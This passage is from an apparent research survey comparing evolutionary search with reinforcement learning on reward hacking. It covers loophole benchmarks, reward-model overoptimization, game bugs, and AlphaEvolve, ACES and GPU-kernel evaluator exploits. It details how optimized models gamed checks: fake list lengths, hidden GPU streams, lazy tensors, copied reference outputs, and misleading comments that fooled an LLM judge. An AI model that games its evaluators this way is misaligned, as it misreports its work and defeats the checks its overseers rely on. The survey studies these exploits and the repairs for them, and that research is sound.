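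The learning rate may have had an even larger effect. Most recipes used 7 × 10⁻⁵, and one used 3 × 10⁻⁵. The ten runs at the lower rate were so uniform that any five of them predicted the median onset of hacking in the other five without error, as did the simulator. The most likely explanation is that hacking did not become dominant before training ended, in which case the researchers record the final step as the onset. Someone who compared runs at the two rates without knowing that the rates differed might have wrongly attributed the difference in hacking to the optimizer.

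In the conciseness experiment, Qiu and colleagues drew 30 answers per question in GRPO to match the 30 copies in ES, whereas the usual number for GRPO on Countdown is eight. If drawing more answers makes hacking start earlier on the conciseness task, as it did in programming, then matching the numbers made GRPO look worse.

The programming runs also show that four seeds provide little evidence. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset in five other runs of the same recipe, their estimates were off by 24% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last. The KL penalty of 0.001 in their standard recipe did not stop hacking from taking over. This doesn't conflict with the finding of Qiu and colleagues, who used a larger penalty that worked. The tasks also differ, since programs with weak tests are much closer to what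 a language model normally writes than strings of symbols are.

Deng and colleagues did not train any models with ES. Their environments would suit a comparison of ES with GRPO, because they have a known loophole, a separate measure of correct solutions and a range of existing GRPO results. A GRPO run takes about 49 GPU-hours for the larger model, so ten runs would take roughly 490, which a university laboratory could manage. To show a difference between the algorithms, models trained with ES would have to solve as many problems without using the loophole as those trained with GRPO, and their onset of hacking would have to fall outside the range seen across GRPO runs that differ only in recipe.

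## Selection and reinforcement learning on the same flawed score

A program can raise a language model's scores without changing the model's weights by selecting among its outputs, either once or over many generations. Reinforcement learning can start from the same model and train it on the same score, which allows a fairly direct comparison. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, from June 2026, compares reinforcement learning with evolutionary search. Reinforcement learning found more loopholes in simulations of real regulations, but the two methods were almost level over the whole benchmark.

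### Loopholes in simulated regulations

The benchmark has 72 simulated sets of rules in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 reproduce real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the same loopholes into invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

An open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters reads the rules and the points each outcome earns, then writes a plan to score as highly as possible. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second language model works out the plan's actions, their consequences and the points they earn.

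A plan that breaks the rules earns no reward. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far. It also earns up to 1 more for its rank among the plans of the same round. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes the loophole for later plans.

Each method was limited to 60 plans per set of rules. Reinforcement learning used ten rounds of six plans and updated the model's weights with a version of GRPO. The evolutionary method, adapted from EvoPrompt, picked two parents from a population of plans, favouring those with higher scores. It had the language model combine and alter the parents, then kept the highest-scoring plans.

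The other two methods were best-of-n sampling and iterated prompting. In best-of-n sampling, the model wrote all 60 plans in one go, without any added rules. In iterated prompting, it received the new rules after each round, but its weights never changed.

The researchers then counted the known loopholes each method had found. A language model matched the plans with the amendments that close the loopholes, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The table shows the average percentage of known loopholes each method found. The last column combines the three published averages, giving each set of rules equal weight.

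| Method | Real regulations (32) | Planted loopholes (20) | Invented worlds (20) | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 56.1 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Iterated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 46.1 |

On the real regulations, a larger share of the strategies found by reinforcement learning also matched a known loophole, 90.9% compared with 78.7% for evolutionary search. The researchers conclude that updating the weights lets the search keep finding new weaknesses as old ones close. They add that the other two sets concentrate on planted loopholes, so there is less to gain from continuing to adapt. That could explain why reinforcement learning loses its lead on those sets, but not why it falls 8.5 points behind best-of-n in the invented worlds.

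Best-of-n involves no training, so its results show what the starting model could already do. In 60 attempts it found more than half of the loopholes in the real regulations, and reinforcement learning raised that share by 7.5 percentage points.

This may be why a KL penalty made so little difference. On three of the real regulations, reinforcement learning found 70% of the loopholes without a penalty and 67% to 73% with penalties of various sizes. A mild penalty stopped the hacking in Qiu and colleagues' conciseness experiment, but the hack there was to write nonsense symbols, which are much further from a model's usual output than a plan that exploits a regulation. Making the model's word choices less random had a larger effect, cutting the share of loopholes found to 57%, and making them more random raised it to 80%.

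### How far to trust the difference

Reinforcement learning's lead on real regulations does not all come from learning. The first plan it contributed matched 44.4% of the amendments on average, compared with 31.9% for the first plan from iterated prompting. If these plans came from the first round, before any weights had changed, learning cannot explain this gap, which is about two-thirds of the final gap between the two methods. The first plan from evolutionary search matched 43.4%, so reinforcement learning gained most of its lead over that method later, as expected if the researchers' explanation is right.

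These percentages also show how broad the plans were. The published figures are consistent with ten amendments for each regulation. If so, each plan matched more than four of them on average, and a plan for cheap air travel matched nine. A method can therefore raise its result by including many tricks in each plan, and the researchers acknowledge that their matching may give broad plans too much credit.

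The results are averages over sets of rules, with no measure of variation between repeated runs. Changes within reinforcement learning also mattered more than the choice of optimizer. Four other models trained in the same way found between 46.3% and 51.9% of the loopholes in the real regulations, less than evolutionary search had found with the original model. When the original model was trained on the real regulations and tested on the other two sets, it did over 15 points better than models trained directly on those sets.

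Evolutionary search may have exploited flaws in the simulator, which the table does not show. A language model rated its plans for the real regulations as more harmful than those from reinforcement learning (2.9 against 1.9 on a four-point scale) but less feasible (1.9 against 2.8). The researchers think the evolved plans relied on invented institutional details. If a plan that nobody could carry out still earned a high score, it exploited the simulator rather than the regulation, which is an environment bug in the terms used here. A search that keeps whatever scores highest would retain such plans.

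The researchers tested whether the model could predict the simulator's scores. When shown two plans, it picked the higher-scoring one only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. However, the plans came from the main reinforcement learning experiment, so the result is little evidence about evolutionary search.

The experiment measures how many loopholes a method finds when each one closes soon after it is found. In ordinary training, loopholes stay open, so an optimizer that finds only one can exploit it until training ends. Evolutionary search could therefore find fewer loopholes than reinforcement learning in this benchmark and still settle on a single exploit just as often in ordinary training.

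### One round of selection against PPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning by measuring how the true score changes as each method raises the proxy score from a reward model.

Best-of-n sampling resembles the first generation of a genetic algorithm. It randomly samples n answers to a prompt and selects the one with the highest proxy score. But it doesn't use that answer to produce a second generation, and the model is unchanged when it receives the next prompt.

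Inheritance can make rare exploits common. Suppose a model produces a hack once in 1,000 answers, and the hack always gets the highest proxy score. Best-of-16 returns it 1.6% of the time. If a second model learned to reproduce those winners exactly, best-of-16 applied to that model would return the hack 22.6% of the time, and a third round would raise this to 98.3%. A single round of best-of-n selection can make an answer at most n times as likely, but repeated selection and reinforcement learning have no such limit.

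Gao and colleagues measured the true score cheaply by using a large reward model, with six billion weights, in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with three million to three billion weights, on the results. They then optimized against a proxy using PPO and best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

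They expressed the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

All possible answers to a prompt can be ranked by proxy score on a scale u from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer from the model is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n answers has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over these best answers. Their average ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, assuming no ties.

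For n = 16, ln n is 2.77 and the fraction is 0.94, so the divergence is about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and d is about 1.35. With 60,000 answers, the divergence is only about 10 nats. The formula does not depend on the quality of the reward model, so selecting with a useless model moves the answers as far as selecting with an excellent one.

Two different curves fitted the gold score:

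best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α describes the initial benefit of optimizing the proxy, and β describes how strongly that benefit declines with distance. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance on the best-of-n curve and at about 2.7 times the peak distance on the PPO curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

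When Gao and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-n selection at equal proxy scores, the two looked similar. PPO at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to achieve the same gain in the gold score, but its gold score eventually reached a higher peak. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence could make selection seem more prone to exploiting the reward model, because PPO needed a much larger divergence both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

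They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare optimizers. The warning also applies to claims that evolution strategies are safer than GRPO because they stay closer to the starting model.

The quality of the proxy had a clearer effect. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores under both methods. Making the answer-writing model five times as large barely changed the gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that, at least in this experiment, someone worried about exploitation should improve the proxy before changing the optimizer.

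Part of the gap would appear with any optimizer. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both vary equally. On average, half of any gain in the proxy is then a gain in the true score, and the other half is noise. This kind of noise makes the true gain smaller than the proxy gain, but it never makes the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's unreliable scores for answers unlike those it was trained on.

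One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n returned "A sponge". With n = 100, it returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With n = 30,000, it returned a description of a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. The "true" score in this experiment therefore came from a reward model with its own faults, so the experiment cannot detect exploits that score well on both models.

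*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the PPO curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true score, the curve had about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) again studies both best-of-n and PPO, using a score that combines several reward models instead of relying on one.

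These experiments make it less likely that gradient updates cause overoptimization, since selection without any updates also produces it. None of them used an evolutionary algorithm, in which the winners pass on their traits. They also measure a gradual loss of quality, so they provide little evidence about sudden exploits such as the million-point bug in Q*bert.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning as game testers

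Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Wuji*, combined evolution and reinforcement learning to find bugs in video games. They first studied 1,349 bugs from four commercial games and designed four automatic checks for bugs. Their system uses reinforcement learning to make progress in a game and evolution to spread its players into parts of the game they have not visited.

Both goals matter because some bugs appear only after a difficult task, and an agent that only plays to win may never find the others. The system found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed.

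A later study, published in 2022, compared Wuji with four other testers on five commercial games. Researchers working with developers at the games company NetEase put 76 bugs from the games' histories back into them. Each tester had five 12-hour runs per game.

The first tester pressed buttons at random. The second, DQN, learned to predict how much reward each action would bring. The third was A2C, a policy-gradient method, and the fourth was A2C with a curiosity reward, which is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The table shows the averages. "Situations covered" is the share of the game's possible states, grouped into broad ranges, that the tester reached.

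| Tester | Bugs found per run, out of 76 | Share of bugs | Situations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 11.4 | 15.0% | 42.9% |
| DQN | 14.2 | 18.7% | 44.6% |
| A2C | 12.6 | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| A2C with curiosity | 17.2 | 22.6% | 51.6% |
| Wuji | 17.6 | 23.2% | 49.6% |

Wuji found five more bugs than plain A2C, but adding curiosity to A2C reduced the gap to less than half a bug per run. The improvement apparently came from encouraging exploration, which both evolution and curiosity can do. Wuji came first in two of the five games, A2C with curiosity in two others, and DQN in the fifth.

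The comparison had no purely evolutionary tester. *Scenario-Driven Neuroevolution* (2026) describes one, called Neatest, which evolves neural networks to play games written in the teaching language Scratch. Neatest picks a line or branch of the game's code that no test has reached and scores each network by

f = AL + x/(x + 1)

where AL, the approach level, says how many decisions in the code still separate the network's play from the target, and x measures how far the nearest decision was from going the right way. Lower scores are better. If a branch needs 10 points and the player has 7, x is 3 and the fraction is 0.75. At 9 points, the fraction falls to 0.5, so evolution can follow the improvement.

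Neatest then replays a successful network with different random seeds to check that it reaches the target reliably. This check would also be useful when counting exploits, since it separates repeatable exploits from lucky accidents. However, Neatest is designed to cover code, so its results do not include a bug count to compare with Wuji's.

Comparisons between testers also depend heavily on how many steps the testers are given. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (2022) gives several learners 10,000 steps to find bugs in a small maze game. It leaves out a version of A2C taken from Wuji, which began to detect bugs only after 300,000 steps and so would have found none within 10,000.

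The software can also be hard to obtain. *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021) reports that its researchers contacted Wuji's developers but could not get the system for a comparison. Other groups' results for Wuji may therefore partly reflect how well they rebuilt it.

More recent testers use language models. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), a tester called TITAN found 82% of nine planted bugs, while Wuji found about 45.5% and human testers about 18%. Wuji tended to follow the same route, while the language-model agents varied their behaviour. The percentages are rough because there were so few bugs, but they again suggest that varied behaviour matters more than how an agent is updated.

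### Finding a bug and profiting from it

A tester only has to trigger a bug once to succeed. A bug becomes an exploit only if it also raises the score and training then makes the behaviour that triggers it more common. Many of the 76 planted bugs made a game crash, freeze or display the wrong number, and most of these wouldn't help an agent playing for points.

The reward can steer an agent away from bugs. In the NetEase tower-defence game, two of the bugs appeared only when a player had destroyed all of its own towers. Agents gained reward for building towers and lost it for destroying them, so the four learning testers never found these two bugs, but the random tester did. Other bugs involved skills that became available only in the last 45 seconds, and only agents that had learned to play well reached them.

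*Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) similarly notes that agents trained to win may not be the best at finding bugs. Wuji and A2C with curiosity did well at finding bugs partly because their designers rewarded them for exploring. Most researchers who train an agent for a task reward exploration less, so a high rate of bug detection is a poor guide to how often an optimizer will game a score in ordinary training. Rewarding exploration can also create new exploits, as with the agent that explored Pokémon Red.

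Researchers could still use the NetEase games to test accidental exploitation, because users can switch each bug on or off. They could plant bugs that raise the score, train evolutionary and policy-gradient players on the normal score, and count how many runs of each come to rely on a bug. They would also need to train both kinds of player with the bugs switched off, to check that each method can learn the game.

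## Program search in which a language model writes the mutations

In the regulation benchmark, the evolutionary method used a language model to rewrite plans. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use one to rewrite computer programs. Because the candidates are code, they can interfere with the scoring software in ways that a simulated robot usually cannot.

### How the loop works

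The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns a score. The system then picks a few high-scoring programs from an archive and shows them to a language model, which writes a changed version. The evaluator scores the new program, and the system adds it to the archive if it is good enough. The cycle repeats thousands of times.

FunSearch (2023) evolves one function in a program and leaves the rest as the user wrote it. AlphaEvolve (2025) can rewrite much more of the code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long.

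Selection works much as it did in GenProg, the earlier program-repair system, but a language model writes the mutations, which GenProg made at random. The model was trained by gradient descent on a huge amount of human code, so its edits often run and do something coherent. Its weights do not change during the search.

A long run can turn up an exploit even if the model rarely writes one. If one new program in 10,000 contains a working exploit, a run of 30,000 programs has about a 95% chance of producing at least one. If the exploit also earns the highest score, the system will keep it and show it to the model as an example to improve on.

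### Exploits in AlphaEvolve

Bäuerle and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes earned high scores by returning an unexpected type of output. This is an environment bug, because the evaluator measures the right thing in principle but lets the program change what is measured.

Such bugs are easy to create in Python, the language of AlphaEvolve's programs. When an evaluator passes a list to a function, the function receives the original list rather than a copy, so it can change the list to make the problem easier before solving it. A check can also accept an invalid output. Suppose an evaluator rejects any answer whose error is greater than 0.01. If the error is the special value "not a number", the answer passes, because Python treats every greater-than comparison with that value as false.

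One user told Bäuerle and colleagues about a program that had defined its own list type and overrode its length. Python lets a custom type define the length that `len()` returns. If a task is to cover some points with as few planes as possible, a program could return 50 planes in a list for which `len()` returns 3.

This exploit worked even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function. The evaluator got the length of the program's output by running code that the program had supplied. Copying the planes into an ordinary list before counting them would probably have prevented the exploit.

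### How often AlphaEvolve's users met exploits

Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and some published papers on the results. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure pattern but give no rate. One participant said that runs that seemed to be doing well were often cheating.

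The researchers logged the evaluation functions and the resulting programs, so they may be able to count the exploits. The count would still be difficult to interpret, because users often started a short exploratory run, found a problem and launched a corrected version. Each restart counts as another experiment, so a mathematician who carefully repaired loopholes would lower the apparent exploit rate by adding experiments without those loopholes.

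Before a long run, users could test their set-up on a small scale, and a critique agent looked for patterns known to lead to reward hacking. This agent was a language model whose prompt contained lessons from the AlphaEvolve team's earlier experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective at spotting common problems, but exploits still often emerged during the search. They acknowledge having little empirical evidence of how well their tools worked, and they did not compare runs with and without the agent.

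A review before the search is best at catching loopholes that people have already seen. The search can try thousands of programs against the evaluator, so it has far more chances to find a new loophole. Users therefore also watched the scores, looked at pictures of the solutions and changed the scoring as they went. One user asked for the best score among solutions with no violations, which is a simple way to check a proxy score against a separate measure.

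### Archives filled by fooling a judge

ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, had a different kind of evaluator, a language model that labelled the skills needed to solve each puzzle, such as recursion or string manipulation. Another language model wrote the puzzles. ACES stored them in an archive based on MAP-Elites, with a place for every combination of ten skills, or 1,024 places if each skill is either needed or not.

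In one experiment, the developers started the archive with only three puzzles. Dharna and colleagues report that the model writing the puzzles began to put a comment at the top of its code listing the skills the puzzle supposedly needed. The code below was often simple and unrelated to those skills. The labelling model repeated the list, so the archive filled up with puzzles that looked much more varied than they were.

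The developers fixed this by showing the labelling model the code without the comments. The fix resembles the one for the robot hand that fooled its human evaluators, since both changed what the judge could see.

Dharna and colleagues describe the generator as lying, but it may just have repeated its instructions in a comment. The ACES prompt requested a puzzle requiring certain skills, and the archive accepted the result because its label placed it in an empty cell. Selection could preserve the mislabelled puzzle without any training that rewarded the model for deception.

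Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, had a similar problem. A safety classifier judged whether each attack had worked, and the search found prompts that fooled the classifier instead of the target model. An archive of such prompts would make the target model look more dangerous than it was. People or a different classifier could reveal the error by checking a sample of the answers, much as Gao and colleagues checked their proxy against a separate reward model.

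### Fast GPU code by evolution

Researchers have used both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics chips (GPUs). Most of this work uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task is to write a faster program that produces the same output as a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The score is usually the speed-up, which is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's.

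In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that used several existing language models to write and combine kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programming. Its archive contained about 30,600 kernels, of which the evaluator had accepted 17,481 as correct.

A Twitter user who tested the kernels found that some had used a memory exploit in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI's first statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), said this had happened in "a number of cases". Its revised report says "a small percentage of cases", and neither gives a figure. The company then made the evaluation code more robust.

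In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the company's later system and a more demanding benchmark. The system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13× on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49× when they excluded tasks they considered contaminated. They attribute most of the original speed-ups to loopholes in KernelBench.

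One of their example kernels ran 124 times as fast as the reference. One step of the task applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, to a list containing only one number. The result was therefore always 1, so the kernel wrote in 1 instead of computing it. This is a flaw in the objective, because the kernel gave the right answer to a badly designed task.

Another task was to multiply a diagonal matrix, which has only zeros off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference program did the full multiplication, zeros included. The evolved kernel just multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, and ran 51 times as fast. Lange and colleagues list it among their examples of kernels that exploit compromised tasks. But *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the same shortcut on the same task as a success for reinforcement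 learning, with a 64-fold speedup.

Both interpretations are reasonable. Someone who wants faster code should welcome the removal of useless multiplications, while someone measuring skill at GPU programming may object that the reference was too easy to beat. But a reader comparing the two papers' lists of exploits would count this behaviour against evolution and not against reinforcement learning.

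The disagreement affects many tasks. Lange and colleagues list 88 of the 200 tasks as compromised. They flagged 62 of these only because a language model judged the reference program inefficient, and the other 26 had problems such as outputs that barely changed with the input. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects both exploits and speed-ups that many engineers would consider legitimate.

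### Fast GPU code by reinforcement learning

CUDA-L1 trains a language model with a version of GRPO and rewards it for the speed-up of its kernels. In the first version, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) exploited the way KernelBench measured time. A GPU can run several queues of tasks, called streams, at once. KernelBench timed only the main stream, so a kernel could move its work to another stream and appear to finish early. The reported overall speed-up was 18-fold.

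Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt was not enough to prevent this, so they made the timer wait for all the streams. After this and other repairs, the average speed-up was 3.12. They kept all 250 tasks, including those that Lange and colleagues exclude.

GitHub users found another exploit in CUDA-L1. A kernel returned an object that looked like the tensor (an array of numbers) the evaluator expected, but the object did the calculation only when the evaluator compared its contents with the correct answer, after the timer had stopped. Li and colleagues responded by accepting only standard tensors whose memory already held data.

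This is almost the same trick as AlphaEvolve's redefined list. In both cases, the program returned an object of a new type, and the evaluator used the object as if it behaved like an ordinary one. AlphaEvolve found the trick by evolutionary search and CUDA-L1 found it by reinforcement learning, but both relied on language models that could write such a class in a few lines.

CUDA-L1 also shrank the calculations it was supposed to perform and reused stored results when a new input had the same memory address as an old one. The developers prohibited both in the prompt. They also added a database of known exploits and a model that checks for cheating whenever the reward jumps, and they limited how much a single very high reward could influence training.

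Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) also used GRPO to train a model, Kevin. In *Kevin*, they report that a small model often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Sometimes it wrote a broken kernel and added code that ran the reference if the kernel failed. The evaluator accepted the output as correct, and the model earned a reward for matching the reference's speed.

Baronio and colleagues explain why such a hack can take over. Their score for a correct kernel was 0.3 plus its speed-up, so a copied reference earned about 1.3, while an incorrect kernel earned 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 16 copies the reference and the other 15 fail, the copy receives a normalized score of

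(1.3 − 0.081) / 0.315 ≈ 3.9

If half the answers had been correct and had all earned 1.3, each of those would have received only 1. The update therefore reinforces a hack most strongly when almost all of the model's other answers fail.

Evolutionary search has a similar weakness. When only one candidate passes the correctness check, it becomes the only useful parent, even if it passed by copying the reference.

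Starting from a more capable model reduced the hacking in Kevin but did not end it. On tasks with several operations, the stronger model rewrote the simple ones and left the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch. The developers began giving zero reward to any kernel that contained certain PyTorch functions or the commands used to fall back on the reference.

They also repaired a fault in KernelBench that let a kernel reuse the memory where the reference program had just stored its answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the output could pass, because the rest of the correct answer was already there. They fixed this by running the new kernel before the reference. Sakana AI's memory exploit may have depended on the same fault, but the descriptions are too brief to confirm this.

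| System | Optimizer | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI CUDA Engineer | Evolution | Memory fault let kernels avoid the correctness check | More robust evaluation code |
| Sakana AI's later system | Evolution | Some tasks had nearly constant outputs or wasteful references | New benchmark with more varied tests |
| CUDA-L1 | Reinforcement learning | Timer watched only one stream | Timer waits for all streams |
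| CUDA-L1 | Reinforcement learning | Evaluator accepted objects that delayed the calculation | Only standard tensors that already hold data |
| Kevin | Reinforcement learning | Evaluator rewarded copies of the reference | No reward for code containing forbidden functions |

### What the GPU comparison can show

The reports give a rate for one exploit by CUDA-L1 but no comparable rate for the AI CUDA Engineer. Even if Sakana AI published one, it would not show which method was more prone to exploits, because the two systems used different language models, prompts and evaluation code.

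Li and colleagues ran evolutionary search on KernelBench, using four existing language models without changing their weights. The average speed-ups ranged from 1.18 to 1.41, well below CUDA-L1's 3.12. They compared speed and correctness but not exploits. To compare exploits, they could have run the evolutionary search with the original, faulty timer and counted how many kernels moved their work to another stream.

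*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) counts exploits by AI agents that wrote GPU code for a newer benchmark. Automatic checks and a language model rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was calculating with less precise numbers than the task required. Another 134 submissions replaced the timing functions so that they reported false times, 100 hid work on other GPU streams, and 67 stored correct results during the correctness check and reused them while the timer ran.

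Hidden streams and stored results had also appeared in CUDA-L1, a different system, which suggests that they depend heavily on how people usually time GPU code and on what language models know about it. The 14.5% is a share of submissions and CUDA-L1's 32.8% is a share of tasks, so the difference doesn't show that one system cheated more.

In all these projects, most repairs changed the evaluator, and the same repair would usually work with either optimizer. For example, a timer that waits for every stream gives accurate times for kernels produced by evolution as well as by reinforcement learning. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applies its own check for gaming to Sakana AI's archive before comparing speeds, rejecting each suspicious kernel and moving to the next fastest.

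Several developers also use language models as judges. Lange and colleagues trained three to look for compilation, memory and numerical errors, with accuracies from 73% to 82%. Such judges can catch mistakes that fixed tests miss. But they read the candidate's code, so a misleading comment could fool them, as one fooled the labelling model in ACES.

### How much a candidate can do to its evaluator

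These cases suggest that what is being optimized may matter more than the optimizer. A program that runs inside its evaluator can change the clock, the inputs or the definition of length, whereas the controller that Ha and Schmidhuber evolved for Doom could only choose movements. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that gaming is especially acute in tests of AI agents that can write and run code.

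Some of the differences in the case reports are explained by what each system was able to do. GenProg's programs could delete the file of correct answers, and Avida's organisms could respond to the inputs of their test environment, while most of the game-playing agents could only press buttons or move. Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also tamper with tests when they have permission to run code, which suggests that being able to run code matters more than whether the search is evolutionary.

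A comment in ACES, however, could not change any software or affect how the puzzle ran in Python, but it changed the puzzle's label because a language model read it. How much a candidate can do therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the candidate, since text that has no effect when the program runs can still influence the score if the evaluator can understand it.

Access to the evaluator also can't explain most objective flaws. Sims's falling towers and the boat in CoastRunners didn't interfere with their evaluators, because the scores already rewarded what they did. Such access can't explain all of the difference in the published collections either. Even in robot and game tasks, where candidates usually can't alter their evaluators, most of the evolved exploits in Krakovna's list came from environment bugs.

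A candidate's abilities determine which exploits are possible, but the search still has to find them. GenProg only deleted, inserted and swapped statements that a program already contained, so it could not have defined a new type of list with a false length, which a language model can write in a single mutation. A better source of mutations can therefore make exploits more likely even when the selection method and the evaluator stay the same.

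Researchers could test this by comparing the usual arrangement with one that runs each candidate in a separate process and returns only plain numbers. If tampering depends mainly on access to the evaluator, it should become much rarer under both evolution and reinforcement learning, while exploitation of flaws in the objective should remain about as common. Repeating the experiment with random edits in place of the language model's would show how much the model contributes.

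### Where the line between the optimizers disappears

In AlphaEvolve, a gradient-trained model proposes the exploit and evolutionary selection keeps it. Calling the result an evolved exploit may credit selection with an idea that came from the model's training. Many current language models were also trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and NIST notes that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking during training. An evolutionary search that uses such a model could reproduce behavior the model learned through reinforcement learning.

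CUDA-L1 starts from reinforcement learning and adds parts of evolutionary search. It keeps an archive of earlier kernels and shows the model two at a time, favoring those with high scores. This is close to the evolutionary loop, except that GRPO also updates the model's weights. Li and colleagues call evolutionary search with a fixed language model a "degenerate case" of their method, meaning the same method without the weight updates. Kernel-Smith uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes its mutations.

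Updating the weights could still affect how exploits spread. With a fixed model, an evolutionary search usually works on one task at a time, so each search has to find the exploit again unless the developers share examples between tasks. CUDA-L1 trained one model on many tasks, so an exploit rewarded on one task could become more likely on all the others. This may help explain why nearly a third of its kernels used the same timing trick, although the trick was also available on every task.

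After fixing an evaluator, developers can rescore an evolutionary system's archive and discard the kernels that fail, without changing the language model. But a model trained by reinforcement learning may keep trying the exploit until further training makes it less likely. To measure this difference, researchers could give both systems the same starting model and the same faulty timer, repair the timer halfway through, and count how many new kernels still contain code meant to hide work from the timer.
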